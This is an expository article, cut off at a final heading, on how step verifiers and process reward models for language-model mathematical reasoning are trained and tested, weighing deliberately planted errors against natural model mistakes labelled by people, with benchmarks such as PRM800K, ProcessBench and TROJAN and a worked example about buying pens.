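# Planted errors and natural mistakes in language models' mathematical reasoning

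## Step-by-step solutions and two sources of wrong steps

Large language models write out solutions to mathematical problems as text, and developers train or prompt them to divide that text into steps. A step is a part of the solution, usually a line or a short paragraph, that a reader can judge right or wrong. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained their model to start a new line for each step so that people could mark the steps one at a time. Much later work builds on their OpenAI study, *Let's Verify Step by Step*.

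A step verifier is a second model that marks each step of a solution. It can be used to choose among attempts. Lightman and colleagues generated 1,860 solutions to each test problem, scored each solution by multiplying the verifier's probabilities that its individual steps were correct, and kept the one with the highest score. This method solved 78.2% of a representative set of competition-style problems. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes two further uses. A verifier can guide a search, so that the solving model drops a bad approach before finishing it. It can also supply rewards in reinforcement learning, so that the solving model gets feedback on each step and not only on the final answer.

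Checking only the final answer takes less work than checking each step, but it misses solutions that reach the right number by bad reasoning, and a proof has no final number to check. Checking proofs has become a bigger problem as models have improved. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) describes checking long machine-written proofs as a bottleneck, now that AI systems produce them even for long-standing open problems.

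Step verifiers come in two main kinds. A process reward model (PRM) gives each step a score for correctness, usually a probability. A critic is a language model, often a general-purpose one with a suitable prompt, that discusses the solution in words and then identifies the wrong step. The two kinds overlap, since some models that researchers call PRMs write a critique before they give a score. Some papers also use "PRM" for a model that estimates the chance that a partial solution will end in the right answer, a meaning that Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) set aside in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*. That chance differs from correctness because it can be high even after a wrong step, if the solver is likely to notice the mistake and fix it.

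### Ana's pens

A verifier might have to check solutions to a problem like this one. Pens cost 3 for $2. Ana buys 12 pens and pays with $20. How much change is due?

| Step | Correct solution | Planted slip | Misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 / 3 = 4 | 12 / 3 = 4 | 12 / 2 = 6 |
| 2 | 4 × 2 = 8 | 4 × 2 = 6 | 6 × 3 = 18 |
| 3 | 20 − 8 = 12 | 20 − 6 = 14 | 20 − 18 = 2 |

Somebody made the slip by changing the 8 in step 2 of the correct solution to a 6 and reworking the last line to match. In the misreading, the solver took "3 for $2" as "2 for $3", which gives 6 pairs of pens, a bill of $18 and $2 change. Every calculation in that column is right. A checker that only redid the arithmetic would catch the slip but miss the misreading.

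A planted error is a wrong step that someone makes on purpose by altering a correct solution, either by a fixed rule or with the help of a language model. A natural error is a wrong step that a language model produced while trying to solve the problem. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues specify that the model behind their own collection of natural errors "is never instructed to make a mistake". The two terms describe where an error came from, not what it looks like. Either source can produce an incorrect multiplication or a misread price, and much of the argument is about how often each source produces each kind of error.

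Some natural errors are also on-policy, meaning that they were made by the same model that is being trained or tested. A wrong step by a small open model is a natural error even when it is used to train or test another model, but it is on-policy only for the small model. Models make different kinds of mistakes, so one model's errors may be a poor guide to another's.

### The first error

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) defines a step as wrong if its conclusion is false or does not follow from what came before. The second condition includes steps that are true but not yet established, and researchers disagree on how strictly to treat these. *PROCESSBENCH* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of model-written solutions with expert labels, counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution. Lafuente-Mercado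 and colleagues note that their own labels can differ on such steps. Two datasets can therefore label the same step differently without either label resting on a mathematical mistake.

Steps are harder to label once an earlier step is wrong. In the planted slip, step 3 correctly subtracts 6 from 20, but the result, 14, is wrong because the 6 came from an earlier mistake. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) prompts a critic to check whether a step would still be wrong if every earlier step were correct. If so, the step contains a new error. If its reasoning is valid and only the inherited value is bad, the step is classed as propagated. By that test, 4 × 2 = 6 is a new error and 20 − 6 = 14 is a propagated one. In the misreading, the only new error is the wrong price in step 1, and steps 2 and 3 calculate correctly from that price.

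Most researchers avoid the difficulty by focusing on the first error, the earliest step that is wrong given the problem and the steps before it. Lightman and colleagues gave their verifier labels only up to that step. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues label the first wrong step and everything after it incorrect, which gives the same information. Under either convention, the first error is at step 2 in the planted slip and at step 1 in the misreading.

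Finding the first error is harder than sorting steps into good and bad. Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, tested models on 100 artificial chains of logical reasoning, each 7 to 10 steps long. GPT-5 classified steps correctly at a rate of 0.866 but located the first unsupported step at a rate of only 0.575. Gemini 3.1, the strongest model they tested, scored 0.941 and 0.825.

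### Why a verifier needs wrong steps

The usual training objective for a PRM shows why correct solutions are not enough. In the notation of Gadetsky and colleagues, a solution has T steps, and j is the position of the first error, with j = T + 1 if there is none. Training raises the probability that the PRM gives to the true position. For a flawed solution, the logarithm of that probability is

log P(step j is wrong) + the sum, over every step t before j, of log P(step t is correct)

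For the planted slip, j = 2, so the PRM is rewarded for labeling step 1 correct and step 2 wrong, and step 3 has no effect. For the correct solution, j = 4 and the first term drops out, so the PRM is rewarded only for labeling steps correct. Only wrong steps in the training data penalize the PRM for labeling every step correct regardless of its content. If the data contained only correct solutions, that strategy could get a perfect score.

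Wrong steps are common, but few have reliable labels. Lightman and colleagues paid people to judge about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Human marking of harder mathematics costs more per step because fewer people can do it. Planting errors can avoid this cost because whoever changes a step already knows where the error is, provided that the change actually made the step wrong.

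### Scoring a verifier

Tests need wrong steps too, and they need correct solutions alongside them. The usual score comes from Zheng, Zhang and colleagues. Let a be the verifier's accuracy on flawed solutions, counting a success only when it names exactly the step where the first error occurs. Let b be its accuracy on correct solutions, where success means finding nothing wrong. The score is the harmonic mean of the two:

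F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

F1 uses a harmonic mean because it stays close to the smaller of its two numbers. A verifier that accepts every solution passes all the correct ones, so b = 1, but catches no errors, so a = 0. Its F1 is therefore (2 × 0 × 1) / (0 + 1) = 0. By plain accuracy, the same verifier would score 48% on the grade-school part of the benchmark, because 193 of the 400 solutions there are correct and 207 are flawed. A verifier that marked the first step of every solution as wrong would have b = 0 and would also have an F1 of zero, however many first-step errors it caught.

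Real models come close to both extremes. On those grade-school solutions, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model from 2024, accepted all of the correct ones but located the error in only 7.7% of the flawed ones, for an F1 of 14.3 out of 100. Llama-3.1-8B located 44.4% of the errors but accepted only 6.2% of the correct solutions, for an F1 of 10.9. Models have since improved a great deal. In October 2026, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues measured average F1 scores between 79.8 and 84.9 for four commercial models across the whole benchmark, which also includes olympiad problems. A 4-billion-parameter verifier they trained on the human labels from Lightman and colleagues reached 83.0.

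F1 more commonly means the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged steps that are wrong) and recall (the share of wrong steps that the verifier flags). *FG-PRM* (Li, Luo and Du, 2024) reports this F1 separately for each type of error. The two kinds of F1 are not comparable.

A single F1 score also doesn't settle how good a verifier is, because a depends on which mistakes the test contains. Suppose a verifier redoes every calculation perfectly and checks nothing else. On a test made of correct solutions and slips like 4 × 2 = 6, it has a = 1 and b = 1, so its F1 is 1. If the slips are replaced with misreadings like Ana's, the same verifier has a = 0 and an F1 of 0. If half the mistakes are slips and half are misreadings, it has a = 0.5 and an F1 of about 0.67.

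### Two ways of drawing an error

The dispute between planted and natural errors is easiest to state as a difference between two random draws. Write x for the problem and s₁, s₂ and so on for the steps of a correct solution. A corrupter picks a position t and draws a wrong step given the correct one:

s′ₜ ~ C( · | sₜ, x, s₁, …, sₜ₋₁ )

A model that is solving the problem has no correct step in hand. It draws each step given the problem and its own earlier steps, here written r₁, r₂ and so on:

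rₜ ~ M( · | x, r₁, …, rₜ₋₁ )

Its natural first error is simply the first rₜ that turns out to be wrong.

Corrupters vary in how much of this information they use. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025) uses a set of rules for long multiplication. Given a correct addition, the rules add or drop a carry half of the time and otherwise change the result in another way, such as replacing a digit. Li, Luo and Du use a language model, which first checks whether a correct step could contain a given type of mistake. A false fact, for example, is hard to fit into a line of pure arithmetic. The model then writes the wrong step, using the problem, the correct steps so far, instructions for that type of mistake and two worked examples. Chi and Wang work with formal logic, where a program can check that the altered step does not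 follow from the steps before it and then recompute the rest of the chain.

In all of these, the designer decides where the error goes and what sort it is. When a model makes a mistake while solving a problem, the mistake can occur at any point, follows steps in the model's own style, and often has a cause earlier than the line where it shows. For example, to turn the correct solution for Ana's pens into the misreading, a corrupter would have to change the 3 to a 2 in step 1 and the 2 to a 3 in step 2. If it changed only step 1 and recomputed the rest, it would get 6 × 2 = 12 and $8 change, which is wrong but isn't the result of swapping the two numbers in the price.

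Planted errors can still be useful. Whether C can stand in for M may depend on the use. For training, planted errors are good enough if a verifier that learns from them also catches the model's errors. For testing, they are good enough if they rank verifiers in the same order as natural errors would, even if every score is too high. Neither use requires the two distributions to be identical. But closely matching the model's wrong lines may not be enough. Wu and colleagues argue that a model's own errors depend on context, so a corrupter could produce the same wrong lines as the model at roughly the same rates and still put them where the model would not have written them.

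Chi and Wang argue for planting errors. A corrupted solution has the same opening steps as a correct one, so the location and type of its first error are known in advance, although they concede that their templates may not cover the range of errors that models make in open-ended reasoning. Lightman and colleagues, and later Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, collect models' own attempts at solutions and pay people to find the mistakes. Others want errors that remain useful as models improve, without the cost of human marking. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues use software to label natural mistakes, while Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, train a model to corrupt solutions and reward it when the verifier misses a wrong step.

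## The case for planted errors

Planting an error saves the work of finding and classifying one, which takes time and skill even in easy mathematics. Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022) struggled to get crowd workers to mark short model-written answers accurately for *ROSCOE*, an early set of automatic scores for step-by-step reasoning, even at average pay above $30 an hour. They turned to five experts, who needed about two and a half minutes per answer.

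Planting can also supply enough examples of rare mistakes to study. Those experts marked 200 solutions to grade-school problems, and only 7 contained an arithmetic error. At that rate, they would have had to read nearly 2,900 solutions to collect 100 arithmetic errors, which would have taken about 120 hours. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning of Large Language Models*, instead had GPT-4 write 100 solutions with arithmetic errors. They did the same for eight other types of mistake and for a second set of problems, which gave them 1,800 flawed solutions. Having equal numbers of each type let them compare how well a model handled different mistakes, which they could not have done with only seven natural arithmetic errors. GPT-4's average accuracy at noticing, locating, naming and correcting errors was 0.878 for misused formulas but only 0.606 for miscalculations.

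Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, similarly complain that nobody controls which errors appear in collections of model-written proofs, so it is hard to tell which ones a grader cannot detect. Control over the type of error also helps in training experiments. *Can Large Reasoning Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (2025) starts a model's reasoning with either a calculation error or a reasoning error, such as a misapplied rule, and tests how well the model recovers from each.

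Every planted error can be paired with the correct solution it was made from. A verifier trained on natural attempts can do fairly well just by guessing how hard the problem is, because wrong attempts tend to come from harder problems. Pairs remove that shortcut because both solutions belong to the same problem. Golovneva and colleagues used such pairs to fine-tune the model that turns text into vectors for their scores. Training pulled each problem's vector towards that of its correct solution and away from that of the corrupted version.

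Planted errors are also easy to produce in large numbers, at least where correct solutions already exist, because a program can corrupt one solution in many ways.

Ospanov and colleagues grant that planted and natural errors are distributed differently but argue that they have a "functional overlap", meaning that a grader trained on planted errors also gets better at grading real proofs.

### Editing by rule

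The simplest method needs no language model, only a program that changes a number or symbol in a correct solution. Step 2 of Ana's solution is 4 × 2 = 8. Changing the result gives the slip 4 × 2 = 6. Changing the operator and recomputing gives 4 + 2 = 6, where the sum is right but the operation is wrong. Changing an operand and recomputing gives 4 × 3 = 12, as if each group of pens cost $3. The last two look like mistakes of understanding, but a program can make them as easily as the first.

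The designer must then decide whether to revise the later steps. If step 3 still reads 20 − 8 = 12, the 8 reveals the planted error.

Golovneva and colleagues wrote twelve rules and applied them to half of the reference solutions in each of their test sets. Four rules are for arithmetic: replace one number, replace one operation, shuffle all the numbers or shuffle all the operations. The other eight work on whole steps or on wording. They repeat, remove, swap, shuffle or negate steps, bring in a step from another solution, change a name or spoil the grammar. Five of the twelve would do this to Ana's solution:

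| Rule | Corrupted solution |
|---|---|
| Replace a number | 12 / 3 = 4; 4 × 2 = 8; 20 − 5 = 12 |
| Replace an operation | 12 / 3 = 4; 4 + 2 = 8; 20 − 8 = 12 |
| Swap two steps | 4 × 2 = 8; 12 / 3 = 4; 20 − 8 = 12 |
| Remove a step | 12 / 3 = 4; 20 − 8 = 12 |
| Repeat a step | 12 / 3 = 4; 4 × 2 = 8; 4 × 2 = 8; 20 − 8 = 12 |

The first two corrupted solutions contain a false line. In the next two, every line is true, but one line uses a number that no earlier line has established. The last repeats a step but contains no mathematical error. ROSCOE scored the general quality of reasoning, so repetition was a fair target for it, but a PRM that learned to mark the repeated step as wrong would be mislabeling a correct step.

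ROSCOE also gave an early hint that planted errors can be easier to detect than natural ones. It measured how well its scores separated flawed solutions from sound ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect separation and 0 is no association. One family of scores reached 0.949 for the type of planted error it detected best in competition problems, and 0.638 for the type of natural error it detected best in grade-school problems. The problems and the lists of faults also differed, so planting may not explain the whole gap.

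### Asking a language model to go wrong

A language model can plant errors that no simple rule would produce, and it can rework the rest of the solution to match. In *Is Your Model Really A Good Math Reasoner?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4-Turbo grade-school problems with correct solutions and told it to start making mistakes at a given step and end with a wrong answer. This produced the error-finding part of their benchmark, MathCheck-GSM, with 516 flawed solutions covering 129 problems and three variants of each.

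Human checkers passed 93.0% of the problems the model had reworded but only 81.4% of the solutions in which it had planted errors, the lowest pass rate of the project's five rewriting tasks.

Li, Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4 more exact instructions. They wrote generation rules for each of their nine types of mistake, added worked examples, and asked for a solution with one error of one type in one step. Three evaluators looked at 180 of the 1,800 results and found that 92.5% followed the instructions. The system that Li, Luo and Du built to plant errors for FG-PRM works similarly.

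A language model may find its own errors easier to spot, which would give it an unfair advantage on a test it wrote. GPT-4 wrote the errors for Li, Wang and colleagues' test and then came first on it. Zhou and colleagues checked for this kind of bias by comparing their overall ranking with a ranking on items that no model had rewritten. The two rankings were close, and the researchers judged any remaining bias acceptable. Ospanov and colleagues were more cautious and did not test the model that wrote their synthetic errors.

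### TROJAN

The most elaborate of these methods is TROJAN, by Ospanov and colleagues. It plants errors in olympiad proofs, where a marking scheme divides seven points among the parts of the argument. Each error has to lose the right number of points to bring the proof to a particular grade.

They first did this by hand. Starting from reference proofs for the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), they picked target grades at random and damaged the proofs to match. This produced 48 solutions, which they call Trojan-Bench(H). Their tally of the errors has 77 entries:

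| Type | Entries |
|---|---|
| Logical gap | 27 |
| Misapplied theorem | 18 |
| Conceptual error | 12 |
| Computational slip | 8 |
| Incomplete justification | 6 |
| None | 6 |

Only 8 of the 77 planted errors are computational slips, the kind that is easiest to plant by rule, so planting an error need not mean changing digits. But the designers chose the mix, and they explain that they used logical gaps most because these are easy to control and to spot. The table therefore doesn't show how often models leave gaps in proofs.

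The automatic version works in a loop. Claude Opus 4.6 receives the problem, the reference proof, the marking scheme, a target score for each part and one worked example written by a person. It may closely copy the reference proof for parts that should earn full marks. In the other parts, the severity of the error must match the points deducted. An unchecked edge case, for example, might lose one point of three, while a missing argument or a theorem applied where its conditions do not hold would lose all three.

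The same model then grades the result under a separate prompt and compares its marks with the targets. If a part would earn too many marks, the model proposes a more serious error, and if it would earn too few, a partial repair. A third prompt makes the smallest edits needed. The loop stops when the proof has passed the grading step twice in a row, or after five rounds. The team chose these settings from thirteen combinations by having experts grade ten proofs for each, which is a small sample for that choice.

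The output is Trojan-Bench(S), a set of 200 solutions to problems from four competitions. To see whether the grades were right, two experts marked each of 50 sampled proofs. The main measure of agreement was quadratic weighted kappa (QWK):

QWK = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ), with wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / 49

Here Oᵢⱼ is how often one grader gives i points and the other gives j, and Eᵢⱼ is how often chance would produce that pair. The statistic is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Because the difference in points is squared, a three-point disagreement counts nine times as much as a one-point disagreement.

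The intended grades agreed with the experts' grades at a QWK of 0.78, slightly above the 0.76 between the two people who graded the hand-made set. They matched exactly in 67% of cases and came within one point in 83%. In 10% of cases, however, they differed by three points or more, while the two experts never differed from each other by more than one. Those cases look like failed plantings, where the error did more or less damage than intended, rather than ordinary disagreements between graders.

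The hand-made proofs exposed a weakness in some graders. Kimi-K2.5, grading without a marking scheme, gave a proof that deserved 0 points an average of 0.69 over 16 attempts. With the scheme and a reference proof, it gave full marks every time. Ospanov and colleagues explain that the damaged proofs still use the right theorems in the right order, so a weak grader that checks the scheme item by item finds every item present. Planting an error in a reference proof is a good way to expose this weakness because it leaves so much of the original proof intact.

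They also fine-tuned two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B, on the synthetic set and tested them on natural proofs from ProofBench, a separate collection of model-written competition proofs with expert grades. They removed any overlap with the training data. In the table, "with scheme" means the grader also had a reference proof, and the typical error is the root-mean-square difference in points.

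| Test proofs | Model | QWK before → after | Typical error before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted, with scheme | 9B | 0.02 → 0.35 | 4.00 → 2.08 |
| Planted, with scheme | 27B | 0.36 → 0.47 | 2.98 → 2.10 |
| Planted, no scheme | 9B | 0.06 → 0.07 | 2.52 → 2.40 |
| Planted, no scheme | 27B | −0.11 → 0.06 | 4.12 → 2.50 |
| Natural, with scheme | 9B | 0.70 → 0.79 | 2.29 → 1.50 |
| Natural, with scheme | 27B | 0.80 → 0.81 | 1.81 → 1.44 |
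| Natural, no scheme | 9B | 0.47 → 0.53 | 3.16 → 2.32 |
| Natural, no scheme | 27B | 0.49 → 0.48 | 3.08 → 2.36 |

The gains on planted errors come partly from the model's familiarity with the problems. When the team removed the USAMO 2025 problems from the training data and tested the 9B model on them, its QWK with the scheme was 0.23 instead of 0.35, though still far above 0.02. Using a cheaper model to write the errors, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, also got the 9B model to 0.23, which supports the argument from cost.

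The results on natural proofs matter more. The typical error fell in all four comparisons, but QWK rose clearly only for the smaller model. Part of the improvement came from stricter marking. With the scheme, the 9B model gave natural proofs 1.11 points too many on average before training and 0.15 too many after. Stricter marking doesn't explain all of the improvement, because the error that remains after removing the average bias (by subtracting its square from the square of the typical error) also fell, from 2.00 points to 1.49. Some of that fall could come from the model avoiding extreme grades, which would reduce large errors even if it read the proofs no better.

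So there is evidence that training on planted errors helps models grade natural proofs. The experiment did not measure whether it also helps them find the first wrong step. The team also did not train the same models on an equal number of natural proofs with expert grades, so the results do not show whether models learn more from planted errors or from natural proofs.

The table also shows that, before any fine-tuning, both models agreed with the correct grades far better on natural proofs than on planted ones. The two sets contain different problems and probably a different spread of grades, which affects QWK. Still, carefully planted errors can evidently be hard to grade.

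### When the planting fails

The first objection to all these methods is that a corrupted step may not be wrong. A rule that replaces multiplication with addition turns 2 × 2 = 4 into 2 + 2 = 4, which is still true. Whether the step is still valid depends on what the numbers stand for. A language model told to add an error to a step may just reword it or reach the same number in another valid way.

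Omissions are harder to judge. The worked example in the TROJAN prompt concerns the digits of nᵏ written in base 2n. The corrupted proof shows that the last k digits are all large enough but omits the remark that there are no others. This remark is true and takes one line to prove, since nᵏ is less than (2n)ᵏ. The marking scheme deducts a point for the omission. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues used a different rule for their benchmark, counting a missing justification as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution. An annotator following that rule might well find no error in this proof.

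The best filter is a program that can check the step itself. Chi and Wang have one because they work in formal logic, but there is usually no such program for word problems or proofs in ordinary prose. A common substitute is to require a wrong final answer, as Zhou and colleagues did in their instructions to GPT-4-Turbo. A wrong answer shows that the solution contains an error, but not where. If the model was supposed to make an error at step 3 but miscopied a number at step 2, the answer is still wrong, and the label is one step too late. The requirement also excludes bad steps that leave the answer unchanged, and it doesn't work for proofs.

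TROJAN uses a critic instead, but the critic is the same model that wrote the error. If the model misjudges the damage while writing, it may misjudge it again while grading. The proofs in the audit that missed their target by three points or more had been through this critic loop.

People can do better, but it takes more work. Zhou and colleagues had every item checked by hand, which uses up some of the effort saved by planting errors, though confirming an error at a known place should be quicker than searching for one. Checking a sample takes less work but only estimates the failure rate. If the 7.5% failure rate that Li, Wang and colleagues found in their sample holds for all 1,800 solutions, there are about 135 faulty solutions that nobody has identified.

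Even a perfect check that a planted step is wrong would not show that the mistake is plausible. The step 20 − 5 = 12 is certainly wrong, but few solvers would write it. The TROJAN prompts specify errors that a competent but imperfect student would make. That is a sensible standard for human-like mistakes, but the verifiers mostly check the work of language models, which may make different mistakes. The 92.5% figure has the same limit, because it measures whether GPT-4 followed instructions, not whether any solver would have made those mistakes.

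A solution with a planted error also follows the plan of the original solution. In *Ask-Before-Detection*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) objected that earlier tests had planted errors only in the standard solutions supplied with each problem. For 200 grade-school problems, they turned each standard solution into a single expression, rearranged it without changing its value and had GPT-4o write out the new version in steps. For Ana's pens, the new version could find the price of one pen, 2/3 of a dollar, and multiply it by 12. They then planted four types of error in both the standard and the new solutions, choosing the step at random.

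Error detectors did about 7 percentage points worse on the alternative solutions, even though their instructions were to accept any reasonable method. GPT-4o's accuracy on correct and corrupted solutions together fell from 52.9% to 43.4%. A test that used only standard solutions would have missed this. The paired design revealed it, which is a good argument for planting errors, and corrupting more varied solutions is an obvious remedy. But every alternative in the study rearranges a correct calculation, whereas a solver that goes wrong at the start may follow a plan that no correct solution shares.

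## The case for natural mistakes labelled by people

The main reason for collecting natural errors is that a verifier meant to check model-written attempts should be trained and tested on such attempts. People who understand the mathematics should decide where each one fails. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) add in *Hard2Verify* that methods for planting errors often start from human-written solutions, which can differ from model-written ones in style and substance.

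An experiment without planted errors suggests why the plan of a solution matters. In *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) gave language models 2,077 flawed solutions from PRM800K, the dataset that Lightman's team released with *Let's Verify Step by Step*, and asked them to find the first wrong step. GPT-4o found it 39.3% of the time, and adding the reference solution to the prompt raised that only to 43.7%. When GPT-4o first rewrote the reference to follow the method and layout of the flawed attempt, its accuracy reached 49.4%. The same two changes raised Llama 3.1 405B's accuracy from 24.1% to 39.5% and then to 47.9%.

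So part of the work is matching an attempt to a correct solution that took another route. When a corrupter changes one step of a reference solution, this matching isn't needed, because the two texts are identical up to the change. The argument is indirect, since Srivatsa and colleagues did not run the same models on planted errors, and the models they tested date from about 2024. But it fits the drop that Li, Xu and colleagues found when they planted errors in rearranged solutions.

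People also catch mistakes that an answer key misses. On the hardest problems in ProcessBench, experts found a wrong step in 51.8% of the solutions that had reached the right final answer.

### PRM800K

Human labels for the steps of model-written solutions go back at least to Uesato, Kushman and colleagues' *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). They showed annotators a grade-school problem, its reference solution and a model's attempt, and asked them to find the first major mistake. A step counted as a major mistake if it stated something incorrect or if nobody could reach the correct solution without undoing it. They collected 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

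PRM800K is about 80 times as large. Lightman and colleagues collected 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions, then removed the quality-control items and the steps that labellers could not finish, which left the 800,000 labels and 75,000 solutions that people usually cite. A single model, fine-tuned from GPT-4, generated almost all the solutions.

Labelers could mark a step positive, negative or neutral. The paper's main text and its labeling instructions define "neutral" differently. In the main text, it covers ambiguous steps, such as a subtly misleading step or a poor but technically valid idea. In the instructions, a positive step is correct, reasonable and easy to check, and it moves the solution forward. A neutral step is the same except that it makes no progress, and any other step is negative. In a solution to Ana's problem, "Ana pays with $20" would be neutral under the instructions,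 and "12 / 3 = 4, so she buys 4 groups of pens" would be positive.

Labellers following the instructions mark a step as negative if its calculation is correct but hard to check, so a negative label in PRM800K doesn't always mean that the mathematics is wrong. The neutral label let the researchers put off deciding what to do with borderline steps. They got their best results by treating neutral steps as correct, and Zheng and colleagues did the same when they trained a verifier on PRM800K for ProcessBench.

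The choice of which solutions to show labelers mattered more. Their time was expensive, and labeling solutions with obvious slips would have done little to improve the PRM. Lightman and colleagues therefore looked for "convincing wrong-answer solutions". In each of ten rounds, they generated many solutions per problem, scored them with their best PRM so far, and sent labelers the highest-scoring ones that ended in a wrong answer. They then retrained the PRM on the new labels. If a solution has a high score and a wrong answer, the PRM must have misjudged at least one step, unless the answer check was wrong. If the PRM checked only arithmetic, for example, labelers would see Ana's misreading but not the arithmetic slip.

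The team could not afford to have people label a second, randomly chosen dataset for comparison, so they simulated one by having their large PRM label solutions and training smaller PRMs on those labels. In the simulation, 80% of the chosen solutions were the most convincing ones with wrong answers, and the rest were the most convincing of those that remained. They estimated that one label on a solution chosen this way was worth about 2.6 labels on randomly chosen solutions. When they also retrained the selecting model between rounds, as they had when collecting the human labels, training became unstable and the results were no better. The simulation supports choosing convincing mistakes but not retraining the selecting model repeatedly.

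Selection greatly changed the make-up of the data. In an earlier phase, which supplied about 5% of the labels, people judged several alternatives for each next step and wrote their own when all of them were bad. In that phase, 85.1% of solutions ended correctly. In the main phase, only 13.2% did, although 74.1% of individual steps were correct.

Labelers had the final answer but no reference solution, because the researchers did not want to bias them towards one method. To join the main phase, they had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions, and every round included further hidden checks. The 75% threshold is fairly low, and the data must contain some wrong labels.

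The resulting verifier did well on problems from outside its training data. Given 100 attempts at each of 234 questions from recent science exams and mathematics competitions, it picked a correct attempt 72.9% of the time. A verifier trained only on final answers managed 63.8%, and taking the most common answer gave 61.3%. This is good evidence for labeling steps, but it doesn't show whether natural mistakes are better training data than planted ones, because the team trained no verifier on planted errors.

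### ProcessBench

Zheng and colleagues built ProcessBench for testing rather than training, and released it in December 2024. It contains 3,400 solutions to problems from four public collections: 400 from GSM8K (grade school) and 1,000 each from MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, which range from school competitions to olympiads. Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions. Some started a new paragraph for every line and others hardly ever did, so the team had another model redivide the solutions into steps of similar size. The other model altered the content of fewer than 0.5% of the solutions, and the team removed any whose final answer had changed. They then picked equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong answers.

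The annotators had doctoral-level mathematical training and had passed an entrance test, yet they hesitated over olympiad problems they were unsure how to solve. The team then gave them reference solutions, which Lightman's labelers never had, but still told them to check each attempt step by step.

Three experts read each solution. If they disagreed, a fourth and then, if needed, a fifth joined, until three agreed on the first wrong step or agreed that there was no error. The team discarded about 30% of the solutions because five experts produced no such majority. It also discarded the under 1% that had a wrong final answer but no error that the experts could find.

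| Problems | Flawed / correct solutions | Share of right answers with a wrong step | First three experts agreed (flawed) | First three experts agreed (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 207 / 193 | 3.5% | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH | 594 / 406 | 18.8% | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 661 / 339 | 32.2% | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH | 759 / 241 | 51.8% | 47.8% | 80.1% |

The first three experts agreed on only 47.8% of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions. Some of the difference from the correct solutions is expected, because experts can mark a solution as correct in only one way but can place an error at any of the eight or nine steps in a typical flawed solution. Two experts can also see the same mistake but disagree about the step where it begins.

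But these percentages cover only the solutions that were kept. If flawed Omni-MATH solutions were discarded at the average rate of 30%, the first three experts agreed on only about a third of those they read (0.7 × 47.8% ≈ 33%). The true figure is probably lower, because solutions to the hardest problems were likely discarded more often than average.

### ProcessBench scores in 2024 and 2026

Zheng and colleagues used the benchmark to compare verifiers trained on different kinds of label. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematical model, on the human-labelled dataset PRM800K, and it reached an average F1 of 56.5. A verifier from the Math-Shepherd project, which labels a step by how often a model continuing from it reaches the right answer, scored 31.5. The verifier trained on human labels scored higher on all four parts of the benchmark. They concluded that Math-Shepherd-style labels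 depend too much on the model that finishes the solutions, and that right answers reached by bad reasoning make these labels worse.

This comparison is seriously flawed as a test of the labels, though, because the two verifiers also started from different base models. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 38.4 for another 7-billion-parameter verifier trained on PRM800K but built on Llemma, an older mathematical model. That is 18 points below the Qwen verifier trained on the same human labels, and only 7 points above Math-Shepherd's verifier. The labels probably account for well under the full 25-point gap in the original comparison, but their exact share is unknown because training details differed too.

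| Verifier | Type | Reported | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd, 7B | PRM, machine labels | 2024 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B on PRM800K | PRM, human labels | 2024 | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o | Critic | 2024 | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Critic | 2024 | 71.5 |
| o1-mini | Critic | 2024 | 87.9 |
| GPRM-14B | PRM, planted errors and human labels | 2026 | 75.8 |
| 4B verifier on PRM800K | Human labels | 2026 | 83.0 |
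| Best of four commercial models | Critic | 2026 | 84.9 |

The last two scores come from Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues. Their small verifier, trained on labels that people gave in 2023, scored 26.5 points higher than the 2024 verifier trained on the same dataset, so a better base model and better training got much more out of those labels. GPRM was trained first on planted errors and then on difficult examples from PRM800K. The second stage raised the score of its 4-billion-parameter version from 72.3 to 74.3, but it also added reinforcement learning, so the gain can't be attributed to the natural errors alone.

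None of these 2026 scores matches the 87.9 that o1-mini reached in 2024. Different teams used different prompts and sampling, so a gap of three points means little. The best verifiers may also now lose many of their remaining points over labeling conventions rather than mathematics. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues suspect this of the verifier they trained on their own labels, which are stricter about missing justifications. Across three training checkpoints, the number of solutions in which their verifier flagged an error before the official one rose from 158 to 236 to 379. The increase fits their explanation, but they have not audited these early flags, and the training data changed between the first two checkpoints.

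### Other collections

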